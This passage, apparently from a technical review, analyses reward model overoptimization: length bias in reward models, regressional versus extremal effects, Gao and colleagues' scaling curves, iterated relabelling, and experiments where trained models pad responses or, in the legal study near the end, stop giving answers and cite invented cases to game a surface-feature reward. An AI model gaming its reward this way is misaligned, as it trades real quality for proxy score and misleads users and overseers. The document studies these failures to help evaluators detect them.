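One of these newer models, Skywork-Llama-8B, nevertheless tended to score longer responses higher on RewardBench 2, where length and reward had a rank correlation of 0.27. That correlation comes from existing responses to many kinds of prompts, whereas the mathematics test lengthened a particular answer. The same reward model can thus appear to favor length on one set of responses and penalize it on another, so evaluators should measure the curve on the reward model and kind of responses they intend to use.

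### Extrapolation outside the training range

Park and colleagues compared what a model had learned about length inside and outside the range of its training data. They trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on the Helpful and Harmless conversations and on summaries of Reddit posts. The responses people preferred were longer by an average of about 4 tokens in the conversations and 3 in the summaries. The trained models' responses were about twice as long as those in the data, and many were longer than almost all of them.

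DPO has no separate reward model, but rearranging the formula for the ideal optimized model gives an implicit reward. This reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model. Park and colleagues found little or no correlation between the implicit reward and length on the responses in the preference data. On the trained models' own responses, length explained 30% to 46% of the reward's variance. An evaluator who tested only the preference data would have missed this relationship.

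Some of this contrast may come from the wider range of lengths. If length and reward have a correlation of 0.3 on the preference data, and the trained model's responses vary twice as much in length, the same slope produces a correlation of 0.53, and the variance explained rises from 9% to 28%. The wider range cannot explain all of the contrast, because some models that Park and colleagues trained with a penalty on length showed a negative correlation on the preference data but still favored length on their own responses, and a wider range does not turn a negative slope into a positive one.

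Rafailov and colleagues repeated the measurement for Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using summaries that each model wrote for new posts. Length explained much more of the implicit reward in the smallest model than in the two larger ones. Length also explained more when the KL penalty had kept the model close to its starting point. The researchers suggest that a model with limited capacity, or with little room to change, relies more on simple features such as length.

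The result for the KL penalty is compatible with Park and colleagues' finding that a weaker penalty leads to longer responses, because the variance explained by length is a share and can fall even as responses get longer. Under a strong penalty the model changes little, but much of that change may be in length. When the penalty is weaker, length can grow further while other features change even more. A high share therefore does not mean that the responses have become very long.

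Pipis and colleagues later studied looping, a related behavior, and found that smaller models loop more than larger ones in the same family. When the models always chose the most probable token, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its responses and one with 32 billion looped in 37%. Most models also looped more on harder problems, so a larger model may show the same behavior once problems are hard enough. Neither study covers models as large as today's leading ones. Evaluators who test a small model to save money may see more of this problem than they would in the large one, and should repeat the range checks on the large model.

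### Comparing the two distributions

The simplest check is to plot the lengths of natural and optimized responses to the same prompts on one chart, as Park and colleagues did. If the optimized responses fall within the range where natural ones are common, the evaluator at least has data at those lengths. If they form a separate peak at greater lengths, the evaluator is extrapolating from the correlation measured on natural responses.

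Like the correlation, this comparison should be made within each prompt, by measuring how many standard deviations a response's length is from the average length of natural responses to the same prompt. Lee and colleagues use a similar measure, flagging any response more than two standard deviations longer than the average of the model's other attempts at the same problem.

The evaluator next calculates the share of optimized responses that are longer than the 99th percentile of natural response lengths. Without optimization, this share would be 1%. Keeping the longest of n responses raises it to 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 10% for n = 10 and 63% for n = 100. The evaluator needs at least 1,000 natural responses, since with only 100 the percentile depends almost entirely on the one or two longest.

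The count of optimized responses beyond the 99th percentile of natural responses shows how much of the forecast depends on the sparsest part of the data. If 63% of the optimized responses are beyond that point, the natural evidence about them comes from 1% of the sample, or ten responses in a thousand. A high count doesn't prove harm, however. In the mixture example, the 99th percentile is about 340 tokens, and with 20 draws 18% of the selected answers exceed it, although average quality is close to its peak.

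Someone therefore has to read a random sample of the responses beyond that point. If a tenth of them are padded, a sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one padded response. It is best to mix in natural responses of ordinary length without telling readers which are which. Readers should look for repeated points, restatements of the question, and details that seem invented to fill space.

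Automatic measures can help researchers choose what to read, but they do not replace reading. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) measured how often reasoning traces repeated sequences of four words or word fragments, and found more repetition in models that wrote longer traces. Some increase is unavoidable because a longer text has more chances to reuse a phrase, but when the study inspected the traces of the most repetitive model, Qwen3.5-4B, it found that many were stuck in loops. That model performed worst on the tasks where its traces were most repetitive.

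An evaluator can also examine the extremes before optimizing anything. Generating responses takes much less effort than expert marking, so the evaluator can draw 10,000 answers from the starting model and have experts mark only the 100 longest. In the mixture example, about 74 of these would be padded. Their average quality would be about 0.3 standard deviations below the ordinary average, while a straight line fitted to all natural answers would predict about 2 standard deviations above it. This check finds the problem with 100 marks, whereas a random sample would need about 7,400 to include 74 padded answers.

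If the extremes are bad, the evaluator can select only within the range where the relation holds. In the same example, discarding every answer longer than 300 tokens before picking the longest of 100 raises average quality from about 0.2 to about 1.1. This works because ordinary answers still far outnumber padded ones just below 300 tokens.

### Same length, different kind

Optimized responses can also differ from natural ones even when all their lengths fall within the natural range. In the mixture example, only about 3 in 1,000 natural answers of 250 tokens are padded. If the proxy also rewards something that padded answers tend to have, such as a confident tone, training with a length cap could make padded answers of 250 tokens common. The length distributions of natural and optimized answers would overlap almost perfectly, but the relation between length and quality measured on natural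 answers would no longer hold.

Reasoning traces of similar length can differ greatly in other ways. Lee and colleagues divided 960 attempts at competition problems into five groups by length. In the shortest group, incorrect traces recalculated the same numbers 14.6 times per 100 words and correct ones 4.9 times. The gap appeared in every group except the longest. The count comes from a simple search for repeated numbers near arithmetic signs, so it only roughly indicates what the model was doing.

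They also compared two training methods whose responses had almost exactly the same average length, so a plot of lengths would probably not have distinguished them. The model trained with one method wrote phrases that signal giving up on an approach 1.80 times per response and averaged 58.1% accuracy, while the model trained with the other wrote them 1.07 times per response and averaged 59.4%.

The difference can be an improvement. Park and colleagues added a length penalty to DPO and weakened the KL penalty. The resulting models wrote responses about as long as those of a model trained with only a strong KL penalty, but they had moved further from the starting model. GPT-4 also preferred their responses more often, by up to about 20 percentage points on the conversations. So we can't conclude from equal length that the responses are still of the original kind, or that a change has made them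 worse.

To check whether length still predicts quality as it did in natural responses, the evaluator can pair optimized responses with natural ones of about the same length to the same prompts and have experts mark both without knowing which is which. If it does, the two groups should get similar marks, unless the optimized responses are better in other ways. With about 60 responses in each group, a difference of half a standard deviation would be nearly three times its standard error. If the optimized responses are that much worse at the same length, the correlation measured on natural responses doesn't hold for them, even if none of them is unusually long.

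## Optimizing in steps and telling the two effects apart

Checks on existing responses cannot show everything that stronger optimization will produce. An evaluator can learn more by optimizing against the proxy in small steps, scoring the responses at each step with an independent quality measure, and plotting the proxy and quality on the same chart. The chart shows where quality stops rising, and the shape of the curves gives some evidence about whether a shortfall comes from the regressional or the extremal effect.

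### Drawing the two curves

For best-of-n, the evaluator can raise n by a constant factor, for example from 1 to 4, 16, 64 and 256. One pool of responses per prompt is enough for all of these steps. If the pool holds N responses ranked from the lowest proxy score to the highest, the response in place i is the best-scoring of n random picks with probability

C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Weighting each response's quality by this probability gives the average quality of best-of-n. In a pool of 1,000 with n = 100, the top response wins 10% of the time and the second 9%, and the top 50 together account for more than 99% of the wins. For strict selection, experts therefore need to mark only the top of the pool.

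When optimizing by training, the evaluator saves copies of the model at intervals and has each copy answer the same new prompts. Experts should grade the responses from all steps in shuffled order, without knowing which step each came from. The evaluator usually plots the results against the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n, this divergence equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, so the evaluator doesn't have to measure it.

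Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, treats a step at which the proxy rises and independently measured quality falls as a working sign of overoptimization. This sign misses some failures, because optimization can also raise the proxy without changing quality. Wahi describes a production system in which a revised prompt raised a model judge's acceptance rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by imitating the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system identified defects no more precisely than before. The size of the gap between proxy and quality is a less reliable sign, because a proxy that always equals quality plus five points has a large gap but still ranks every response correctly.

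The chart is reliable only if the quality measure is. If the experts overrate length as much as the reward model does, both curves will rise while the responses fill with padding. Wahi advises researchers to state what their independent measure captures instead of treating it as true quality.

### The experiment of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

Gao and colleagues ran the experiment that most later work follows. Human labels at every step would have cost too much, so they used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the measure of quality. They labeled 100,000 pairs of responses by marking the one this model scored higher as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. Finally, they optimized a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, and scored the results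 with the 6-billion-parameter model.

The proxy scores kept rising, while quality rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and measure quality as the gain over the starting model. Two formulas fit the curves well:

best-of-n: quality = d × (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: quality = d × (α − β ln d)

The values of α and β depend on the proxy and the method, although under reinforcement learning Gao and colleagues could use the same α for proxies of every size. This β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty, which this literature also calls β. The researchers found the formulas by trying several on the data, which is normally a reason for doubt. However, they chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near the start, because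 its slope there is infinite.

Suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.2 for some proxy under best-of-n, with quality in standard deviations.

| Responses drawn | d | Linear term, αd | Loss term, βd² | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.90 | 0.72 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 2.87 | 1.64 | 1.22 |
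| 60,000 | 3.16 | 3.16 | 2.00 | 1.16 |

Quality peaks at d = α/2β = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25, which best-of-n reaches at about 1,400 draws. The peak is very flat. A hundred draws yield 94% of the maximum gain, and at 60,000 draws quality is only 0.09 standard deviations below the peak. Experts would have to mark about 1,000 responses at each of the two steps for a difference that small to reach two standard errors. An evaluator with a smaller budget will not locate the peak precisely but loses little quality by stopping well before it.

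Larger proxies had a smaller β, so quality held up longer. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, whatever their size. When the language model being optimized had 6 billion parameters, it gained less than one with 1.2 billion, since it started from better responses, but quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence in both.

KL divergences cannot be compared directly across methods, however. Reinforcement learning needed a far larger divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement. An evaluator who finds that best-of-n is safe up to a divergence of 6 has therefore learned little about where to stop training. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted quality against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher peak.

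For an evaluator worried about length, the main weakness of the experiment is that it measured quality with a reward model. If the large model overrates long responses, padding counts as an improvement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want, so their curves show only how a proxy fails to match its labeler.

### Reading alpha and beta

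The normal model of the regressional effect predicts a straight line on this chart. If proxy scores follow a bell curve, the ideal RLHF solution that raises the average score by s standard deviations has a KL divergence of s²/2, so s = √2 × d. Quality rises by r standard deviations for each standard deviation of the proxy, where r is their correlation. Its gain is therefore

√2 × r × d ≈ 1.41rd,

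which is the formula of Gao and colleagues with α = 1.41r and β = 0. Best-of-n gains slightly less at the same d, by 6% to 9% for n between 4 and 1,000. An evaluator who has measured a correlation of 0.5 on natural responses should thus expect an initial slope of about 0.7. If the slope of the measured curve is much lower from the first steps, the correlation was already misleading for mild optimization.

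The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to d, and α is the slope of the linear part of quality. Gao and colleagues interpret the difference between the two slopes as the regressional effect, the part of the proxy's gain that is only error. The β term bends the quality curve downward, and they attribute it mostly to the extremal effect, as when a reward model keeps rewarding length after longer responses have stopped being better. When d is small, most responses still resemble the training data and the linear term dominates. As d grows, more responses fall outside the range of that data, and the loss grows faster than the gain. On this interpretation, larger proxies have a smaller β because they generalize better to unfamiliar responses.

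This interpretation is plausible, but the fit does not prove it. The procedure does not separate the two effects, and the formulas would fit equally well if something else caused the bend. Causal failure would look like the regressional effect in these curves, so a low α may mean either that the labels are noisy or that the proxy rewards a feature that does not produce quality.

### What a bend in the curve can prove

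A regressional effect can also make quality rise and then fall. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the proxy's error is independent of quality but has a heavy tail, strict selection brings average quality back to its starting level. In the example above with answers worth 5 or 7 points, average quality rose from 6 to 6.93 when the evaluator kept the top half, then fell to 6.81 for the top tenth and 6.54 for the top hundredth. It fell even though the example contains no unusual kinds of response and the relation between quality and error is the same everywhere.

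Keeping a fraction q of the responses has a KL divergence of ln(1/q), so one can fit the best-of-n formula to these three points. With α ≈ 1.5 and β ≈ 0.6, it matches each of them to within about 0.1. An evaluator who followed Gao and colleagues' reading would conclude that the proxy suffers from a strong extremal effect. But for the top 1 in 100,000, the fitted formula predicts a quality of about 4.3, while the true quality is 6.06. The two explanations give very different predictions only beyond the range that an evaluator is likely to test.

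The two effects differ in whether they can push average quality below its starting level, the average for unselected responses. If error is independent of quality, selecting for higher scores cannot do this, however heavy the tail, so a clear fall below that level rules out independent error. Such a fall may be hard to observe, because quality may have to lose its entire gain first. In the worked example with α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n would fall below its starting level only after about 200 billion draws. Training can move much further from the starting model, so it is more likely to produce such a fall.

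Average quality can fall below its starting level even when the responses have not changed in kind. Suppose half the answers to a prompt have a quality of 4 points and half have 8. The proxy is right on average for both groups, but its errors have a standard deviation of 3 for the poor answers and 1 for the good ones. Its correlation with quality is 0.67. Keeping the top tenth by proxy score raises average quality from 6 to 7.1, but keeping the top 0.6% lowers it to 4.5, because very high scores nearly always come from large errors on poor answers. From this fall, the evaluator can conclude only that the proxy's error depends on quality. Someone has to read the selected answers to learn whether they are padded or just unreliably scored.

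### Curves of other shapes

Quality doesn't have to rise first. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, ranked responses by proxy score and examined how quality changes along that ranking. Best-of-n depends only on a response's place in the ranking, so this relation determines how quality changes with the number of draws. In their simplest example, quality rises until the 92nd percentile of the proxy and then drops to zero at the very top, so best-of-n gives the highest quality with 12 or 13 draws.

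They distinguish four shapes:

- Quality improves throughout.
- Quality rises and then falls, which they call reward hacking.
- Quality falls and then rises, which they call reward grokking.
- Quality declines from the first step.

Khalaf and colleagues go too far in claiming to prove that no other shape is possible for any bounded measure of quality. Their proof applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with n, and the conclusion holds only if quality changes direction at most once along the proxy's ranking. Suppose that answers are worth 4 points in the bottom half of the ranking, 8 from there to the 95th percentile, 4 from there to the 99.9th, and 8 in the top 0.1%. Average quality then rises from 5.8 with one draw to 7.0 with four, falls to 4.4 with 80, and rises again to 8.0 with 5,000.

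Such a ranking could arise if a reward model recognized excellent answers but placed padded ones just below them. An evaluator who sees a first peak therefore cannot be sure it is the highest. It is still sensible to stop there, because the decline has already been observed and may not reverse.

Khalaf and colleagues also looked for these shapes in trained proxies. They took 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts, measured quality with an established reward model, and trained proxies with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 preference labels from that model. In half of the training sets, they flipped a quarter of the labels at random. The rise and fall in quality was more pronounced with flipped labels and with less training data. In some runs, quality declined from the start. In some runs with flipped labels, it stayed flat or fell over small and medium n and then recovered. These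 proxies are tiny, so each shape may be more or less common with the reward models that developers use today.

Their algorithm, HedgeTune, uses the same kind of data to find the n at which expected quality stops rising. It needs quality scores for a calibration sample and searches for a single turning point. An evaluator with these scores can first calculate the full curve to check that there is only one.

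### Preference data and the useful amount of optimization

A proxy trained on more preferences should tolerate more optimization. Gao and colleagues saw this happen but found no clean formula for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons in the training data and a KL budget of K, they find that the achievable gain in quality grows roughly as

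√(min{ln M, K}).

According to the law, either the data or the permitted distance from the starting model limits quality, whichever runs out first. The derivation assumes that the quality of possible responses follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

The first comes from the KL budget. Even a perfect proxy cannot raise average quality by more than σ√(2K) when the KL divergence is at most K. This bound is the straight line 1.41d again, with a correlation of 1.

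The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the labels contain no information about any others, so the optimizer can do no better than find the best of those 2M. The expected maximum of m draws from a bell curve is at most σ√(2 ln m) above the average, so quality cannot rise by more than about σ√(2 ln 2M). In the full version, only a share p of the responses suits any given prompt, and pM replaces M. Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset that attains this rate of growth by comparing every pair among about √(2M) responses.

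The KL budget should therefore grow in step with ln M. Since best-of-n has a divergence of about ln n − 1, ten times as many comparisons support about ten times as many draws. The benefit is small, though, because going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases √(ln M) by only 40%. The law does not give the right n for a particular proxy, because the share p is unknown and the constants depend on the setting.

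To test how quality depends on M, the number of preferences used to train the proxy, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the measure of quality. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its preferences, then recorded the highest quality that best-of-n reached with each proxy on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 responses per prompt. For the smallest proxy, a linear fit in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variance in peak quality, versus 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. But a linear fit in ln M explained 99.0%, and it did slightly better than √(ln M) when the researchers made the labels noisy. For the larger proxies, √(ln M) fit better. The evidence that more preferences bring steeply diminishing returns is thus much stronger than the evidence for this exact formula. Aouad and colleagues did not test human labels or models trained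 against the proxy.

In this theory, quality levels off but does not fall once optimization reaches responses unlike any in the data. This is because the theoretical proxy scores each response by its expected quality given the labels, and gives unfamiliar responses an average score. Optimizing such a proxy cannot lower expected quality. Real reward models do not default to an average score for unfamiliar responses. For example, one that has learned to reward length will give a 2,000-word answer a high score even if its training data included no labeled answers that long.

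### Why fresh labels reduce one loss and not the other

If the proxy fails because optimized responses lie outside its training data, an evaluator can collect new preferences on those responses, retrain the proxy and continue. Gao and colleagues calculated what their formula for reinforcement learning implies for this. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k rounds of d/k each, with new labels before every round, and suppose that α and β stay the same and that the distances add up. Total quality is then

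k × (d/k) × (α − β ln(d/k)) = d × (α − β ln d + β ln k).

The linear part is αd whether there is one round or ten, because the linear contributions of small steps add up to that of one large step. The loss grows faster than the distance d, so several short steps produce a smaller total loss than one long step. Splitting the distance into k equal rounds and relabelling between them reduces the loss by βd ln k.

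For α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 4, quality is 1.2 with one round, 2.6 with two and 4.0 with four. Each new reward model is trained on the kind of response that the language model now produces, so the distance from its training data starts again at zero. But its labels are as noisy as the old ones, so optimization still favors responses that the reward model overrates by chance. Relabelling therefore removes much of the extremal loss but leaves the regressional loss unchanged.

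The calculation assumes that α stays constant. If the evaluator keeps the old labels and adds the new ones, the proxy becomes less noisy and α may increase. The formula also fails for very short rounds. With eight rounds in the same example, it predicts a quality of 5.4, which is more than the linear term alone would give. Gao and colleagues note that the result can hold only up to some number of rounds.

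Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tried four rounds of relabelling. They trained a 410-million-parameter model against small reward models and measured quality with a 7-billion-parameter reward model. In the first round, quality fell below zero once the KL divergence exceeded about 200. By the fourth round, quality stayed positive beyond that point, and the gap between proxy and quality had narrowed. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained.

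In one version of their experiment, Wolf and colleagues trained each new reward model only on the latest labels, so it had no more data than the first one. This still prevented the collapse. As the extremal explanation predicts, labels on optimized responses therefore helped because of the responses they covered, and not just because there were more labels. Keeping all the labels worked even better, so the amount of data mattered too.

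In these versions, every round started from the original language model. When the researchers continued from the model that the previous round had over-optimized, it did not recover, and its average quality never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Gao and colleagues' calculation assumes continued training, so an evaluator who wants to keep training the same model across rounds should end each round before quality peaks. Average scores can also look better than they should, because in every round the distributions of proxy and quality scores drifted apart again at high KL divergence, even after the averages had come closer together.

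### Choosing a test

An evaluator can also use the labels from each step to compare optimized responses with natural responses of equal length, and to compare responses with equal proxy scores. Best-of-n selects on the score alone, so it cannot change the average quality of responses with a given score, but training can. If a trained model's responses are worse than the starting model's responses with the same score to the same prompt, training has shifted the responses toward something that the proxy overrates.

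Adding more training data of the same kind is the least informative remedy, because any improvement in quality could be due to either effect. The extra data makes the proxy less noisy, which reduces the regressional effect, but it also includes more of the rare responses that become common under optimization.

| Test | Prediction of the regressional effect | Prediction of the extremal effect | What the test cannot decide |
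|---|---|---|---|
| Measure quality at each step | Quality rises less than the proxy. If independent error has a heavy tail, quality can sink back to its starting level but not below it. | Quality follows the forecast at first, then falls, possibly below its starting level. | What caused a fall that stays above the starting level. A fall below it rules out independent error but does not prove a new kind of response. |
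| Label optimized responses and retrain the proxy on the same number of labels as before | The shortfall stays about the same. | The shortfall shrinks, and quality peaks later. | Whether the responses had changed in kind or the old proxy had extended a trend too far. |
| Compare optimized and natural responses of equal length | Marks are similar. | Optimized responses get lower marks if they are of a different kind. | Whether length has passed the point where it helps, because natural responses of that length are then just as poor. |
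| Compare responses with equal proxy scores before and after training | Marks are similar. | Responses from the trained model get lower marks. | Whether the highest scores were already unreliable before training. |
| Add training data of the old kind | Quality rises faster from the first steps. | Little changes, unless the new data include extreme responses. | Which effect was responsible if quality improves. |

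## What happened when language models were trained on length and style

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023, revised 2024) reports the most thorough experiments on length. It examines how much of the improvement from RLHF comes from longer responses. The experiments used Llama models with 7 billion parameters, which are weak by today's standards, so the figures describe an earlier generation of systems. The study is still useful because it follows length through every stage, from the preference labels to the trained model.

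### From a slight preference in the labels to a strong one in the reward

Singhal and colleagues used three sets of preference data. In WebGPT, people chose between long answers to general questions. In Stack, the preferred answer to a technical question was the one with more upvotes. In RLCD, a language model wrote both responses, and a hidden instruction made one of them worse. The researchers trained a reward model on each set, then trained a language model against it. They measured the correlation between reward and length among eight responses to the same prompt.

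| Dataset | Longer response has the preferred label | Reward model matches the label | Correlation of reward and length | Average tokens before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 | 100 and 230 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 | 203 and 257 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 | 59 and 94 |

Longer responses have the smallest advantage in the WebGPT labels, but the reward model trained on those labels has the strongest correlation with length. This can happen because the labels depend on many things the reward model can't predict, and those things don't affect its scores. A reward model that scored responses only by word count would have a correlation of 1 with length but match only 55.7% of the WebGPT labels. The actual model matched 61.5%, so it had learned little beyond length. An evaluator therefore can't conclude from nearly balanced preference data that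 the reward model's scores will be nearly independent of length.

Singhal and colleagues also recorded how confidently the reward model predicted the preferred response in each training pair. For most pairs, its confidence stayed near zero. When it was confident, it usually favored the longer response, even when it was wrong. The researchers suggest that a small number of easy pairs, in which the longer response won, had a disproportionate effect on training.

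Reward models do not always give longer responses higher scores. When one was trained on judgments of harmlessness, its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, probably because refusals are short and usually harmless. Training against this reward model did not lengthen the responses.

### How much of the reward came from length

To separate the effect of length from other sources of the reward gain, Singhal and colleagues grouped responses from before and after training by length, with each group spanning 20 tokens. Within each group, they subtracted the average reward before training from the average reward after it. They then averaged these differences, giving more weight to groups with more responses. Finally, they divided this average by the overall gain in reward to find the share of the gain that remains among responses of similar length.

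Suppose the starting model writes 80 short responses with an average reward of 0 and 20 long ones with an average reward of 1. The trained model writes 20 short responses averaging 0.1 and 80 long ones averaging 1.1. The overall average reward rises from 0.2 to 0.9, a gain of 0.7. Within each length group it rises by only 0.1, so improvement at a given length accounts for 0.1/0.7, or 14%, of the gain. The rest comes from writing long responses more often.

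The share of the reward gain not explained by length was 2% for WebGPT, 53% for Stack and 27% for RLCD. Stack's starting responses were already close to the length limit, which left less reward to gain from length. For WebGPT, few of the trained model's responses were as short as the starting model's, so the 2% is based on a small overlap in length. With a KL penalty three times as strong, response lengths stayed closer to those of the starting model, and the WebGPT share was 15%.

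These shares describe reward, not quality, and a low share does not prove that the extra text was padding. If training taught a model to add a useful reason to every answer, length and quality would rise together, and a comparison at equal length would miss much of the improvement. In one published WebGPT example, the question is which of four mixtures a magnet can separate. The starting model chose paper cups and plastic cups. The trained model correctly chose iron nails and aluminum nails, then added a paragraph that mostly explained why a magnet could not separate the other mixtures.

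Later summaries sometimes overstate what the experiments showed. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* credits the study with showing that models learn to pad their text with repetition and empty phrases. Singhal and colleagues measured length, reward and the preferences of model judges, but not how much of the added text was empty.

### Length as the only reward

Singhal and colleagues next replaced the reward model with a formula that knew nothing about content:

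reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|,

where L is a target length. The reward is highest when a response has exactly L tokens. They set L to 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. For comparison, they also drew eight responses from the starting model and kept the longest. Simulated raters, built from OpenAI models of the time, compared the results with ordinary responses from the starting model on 500 prompts per dataset. The table shows how often they preferred the new response, with its average length in tokens.

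| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Training on length only | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Training on length only, without a KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight responses | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

Each percentage has a margin of error of about four points, so these judges could not distinguish training on a learned reward from training on length. This is strong evidence against the reward models, since whatever they had learned about content gave the trained models no advantage the judges could detect. It is weaker evidence about what makes an answer good, because the judges were models that may favor length, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge.

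The same table supports a more favorable view of length. On WebGPT and RLCD, training on length produced shorter responses than picking the longest of eight, and the judges preferred them. A bias toward length can't explain that preference, so training must have changed something besides the number of words. Such a bias could still inflate the win rates against the starting model, whose responses were shorter.

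Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty leads a model trained to write longer responses to add description rather than repeat itself, because repetitive text is improbable under the starting model. The runs without the penalty fit this explanation. On WebGPT and RLCD, they produced much longer responses that did little or no better than the starting model's. If so, longer responses can also contain more content as long as the model stays close to its natural way of writing. But the longest of eight random responses may also be unusually rambling, which would make the comparison with them too easy to win.

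### Attempts to stop the growth

The researchers then tried to improve the models without making their responses longer, in some cases by changing the training step. On WebGPT, they rescaled the reward in one run and left overlong responses out of training in another. Average length fell from 230 tokens with standard training to 128 and 127, and the judges preferred these shorter responses to the standard ones 49% and 48% of the time. The extra hundred or so tokens therefore brought no detectable benefit, even with judges that may be biased toward longer responses.

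On RLCD the extra length seemed to matter more. Rescaling cut the average response from 94 to 82 tokens, and the judges preferred the result only 41% of the time. A direct penalty for length prevented the reward from rising on WebGPT and Stack. In every run that worked, responses were still longer than those of the starting model.

Singhal and colleagues also changed the preference data, removing pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often at each difference in length. On WebGPT, a reward model trained on the remaining pairs matched only 52.6% of labels, close to chance. On RLCD, the correlation between reward and length barely changed, at 0.62.

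Balancing worked well on Stack. The correlation dropped to −0.09, and the language model trained on the new reward averaged 148 tokens, fewer than the starting model's 203. The judges preferred it 57% of the time to the standard model, which averaged 257 tokens. The Stack preference data contained something besides length that a reward model could learn, and it was enough to produce better, shorter answers.

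The researchers also added pairs in which the losing response answered a different question. On WebGPT, this halved the correlation with length, to 0.35, and slightly improved the reward model's accuracy. But on RLCD, the judges preferred the standard language model to the resulting one. None of the changes worked on all three datasets.

### Length in more recent training

The training algorithm can lengthen responses even when the reward doesn't favor length. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving machine-written code, cites a finding by Liu and colleagues that GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, itself lengthens responses, especially wrong ones. In its original form, GRPO averages the training signal over a response's tokens, so each token of a long wrong answer receives a weaker correction than each token of a short one. An evaluator who sees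 responses get longer should check the algorithm before concluding that the reward favors length.

Responses can also get shorter. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B with a reward for correct answers. Median response length fell during training, whether the rewards were accurate or had some errors added. The paper suggests that shorter responses may help a model finish within its token limit.

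Length rose again when models were trained with model graders on open-ended professional tasks. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), average responses grew from about 1,900 tokens on legal tasks and 2,400 on financial tasks to about 4,900, whichever grader supplied the reward. According to the paper, these observations don't show whether the added length was useful elaboration or padding. In one run, average length instead fell from 808 tokens to about one.

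Li and colleagues provide the best recent evidence that some of the growth is unnecessary. Their length-aware method matched or beat standard training on Qwen3-8B with half the tokens. Responses grew throughout standard training, but under the length-aware method they grew and then shrank. Li and colleagues interpret this as the model first finding improvements and then removing what was unnecessary.

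### A model rewarded for sounding like a lawyer

The clearest collapse comes from *Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026), which trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions. The reward depended only on citations, legal terms and length, not on whether the answer was correct. Sahoo and Shenk measured each feature in standard deviations from the starting model's average, capped the result at three, and gave the features weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3.

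| On 320 new questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Responses with an answer in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, among those with such an answer | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Correct, among all responses | 50.0% | 7.2% |

Accuracy fell in all 16 types of legal question, mostly because the model stopped giving answers in the required form. If it had still used that form 90% of the time, total accuracy would have been 50% even at its old accuracy on such answers. Its accuracy on answers in the required form was higher after training, but this is not good evidence of improvement because there were only about 35 of them. On a smaller test set, only one of the five answers given after training was correct.

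Sahoo and Shenk caution that a limit of 256 tokens may have cut the answers off. The instructions told the model to put its answer last. The reward increased with length up to about 308 words, more than fits in 256 tokens, and responses averaged 250 tokens in the second half of training. The model may have learned to avoid committing to an answer, or it may have run out of space before reaching the answer line. Testing the trained model with a higher limit would help decide between these explanations, but they had not done so. They also trained only one model with one random seed.

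The paper offers a proof that never answering is optimal under this reward, because an answer line adds nothing to the reward. But a long response that ends with an answer gets the same reward as an equally long one without it, so the proof doesn't explain why nine in ten responses lacked an answer. The token limit would explain the missing answers.

These features were also probably never correlates of quality. Before training, Sahoo and Shenk scored how lawyerly each response looked, and the score depended almost entirely on length. On 84 test questions, responses with higher scores were slightly less likely to be correct. An evaluator who had checked this correlation on natural responses would have rejected the reward before training. The experiment shows how badly optimizing surface features can go, but not how a correlation that holds on natural responses fails under optimization.

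The same score, meant to warn of trouble during training, rose to nearly its maximum for almost every response because it measured what the reward was already increasing. A check on whether citations looked plausible did no better. It passed all 12 case names it found in the trained model's responses on the smaller test set, including "Boxx v. Long", which appeared five times. Sahoo and Shenk conclude that only searching a case database can show whether a citation is real.

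### When human raters are misled

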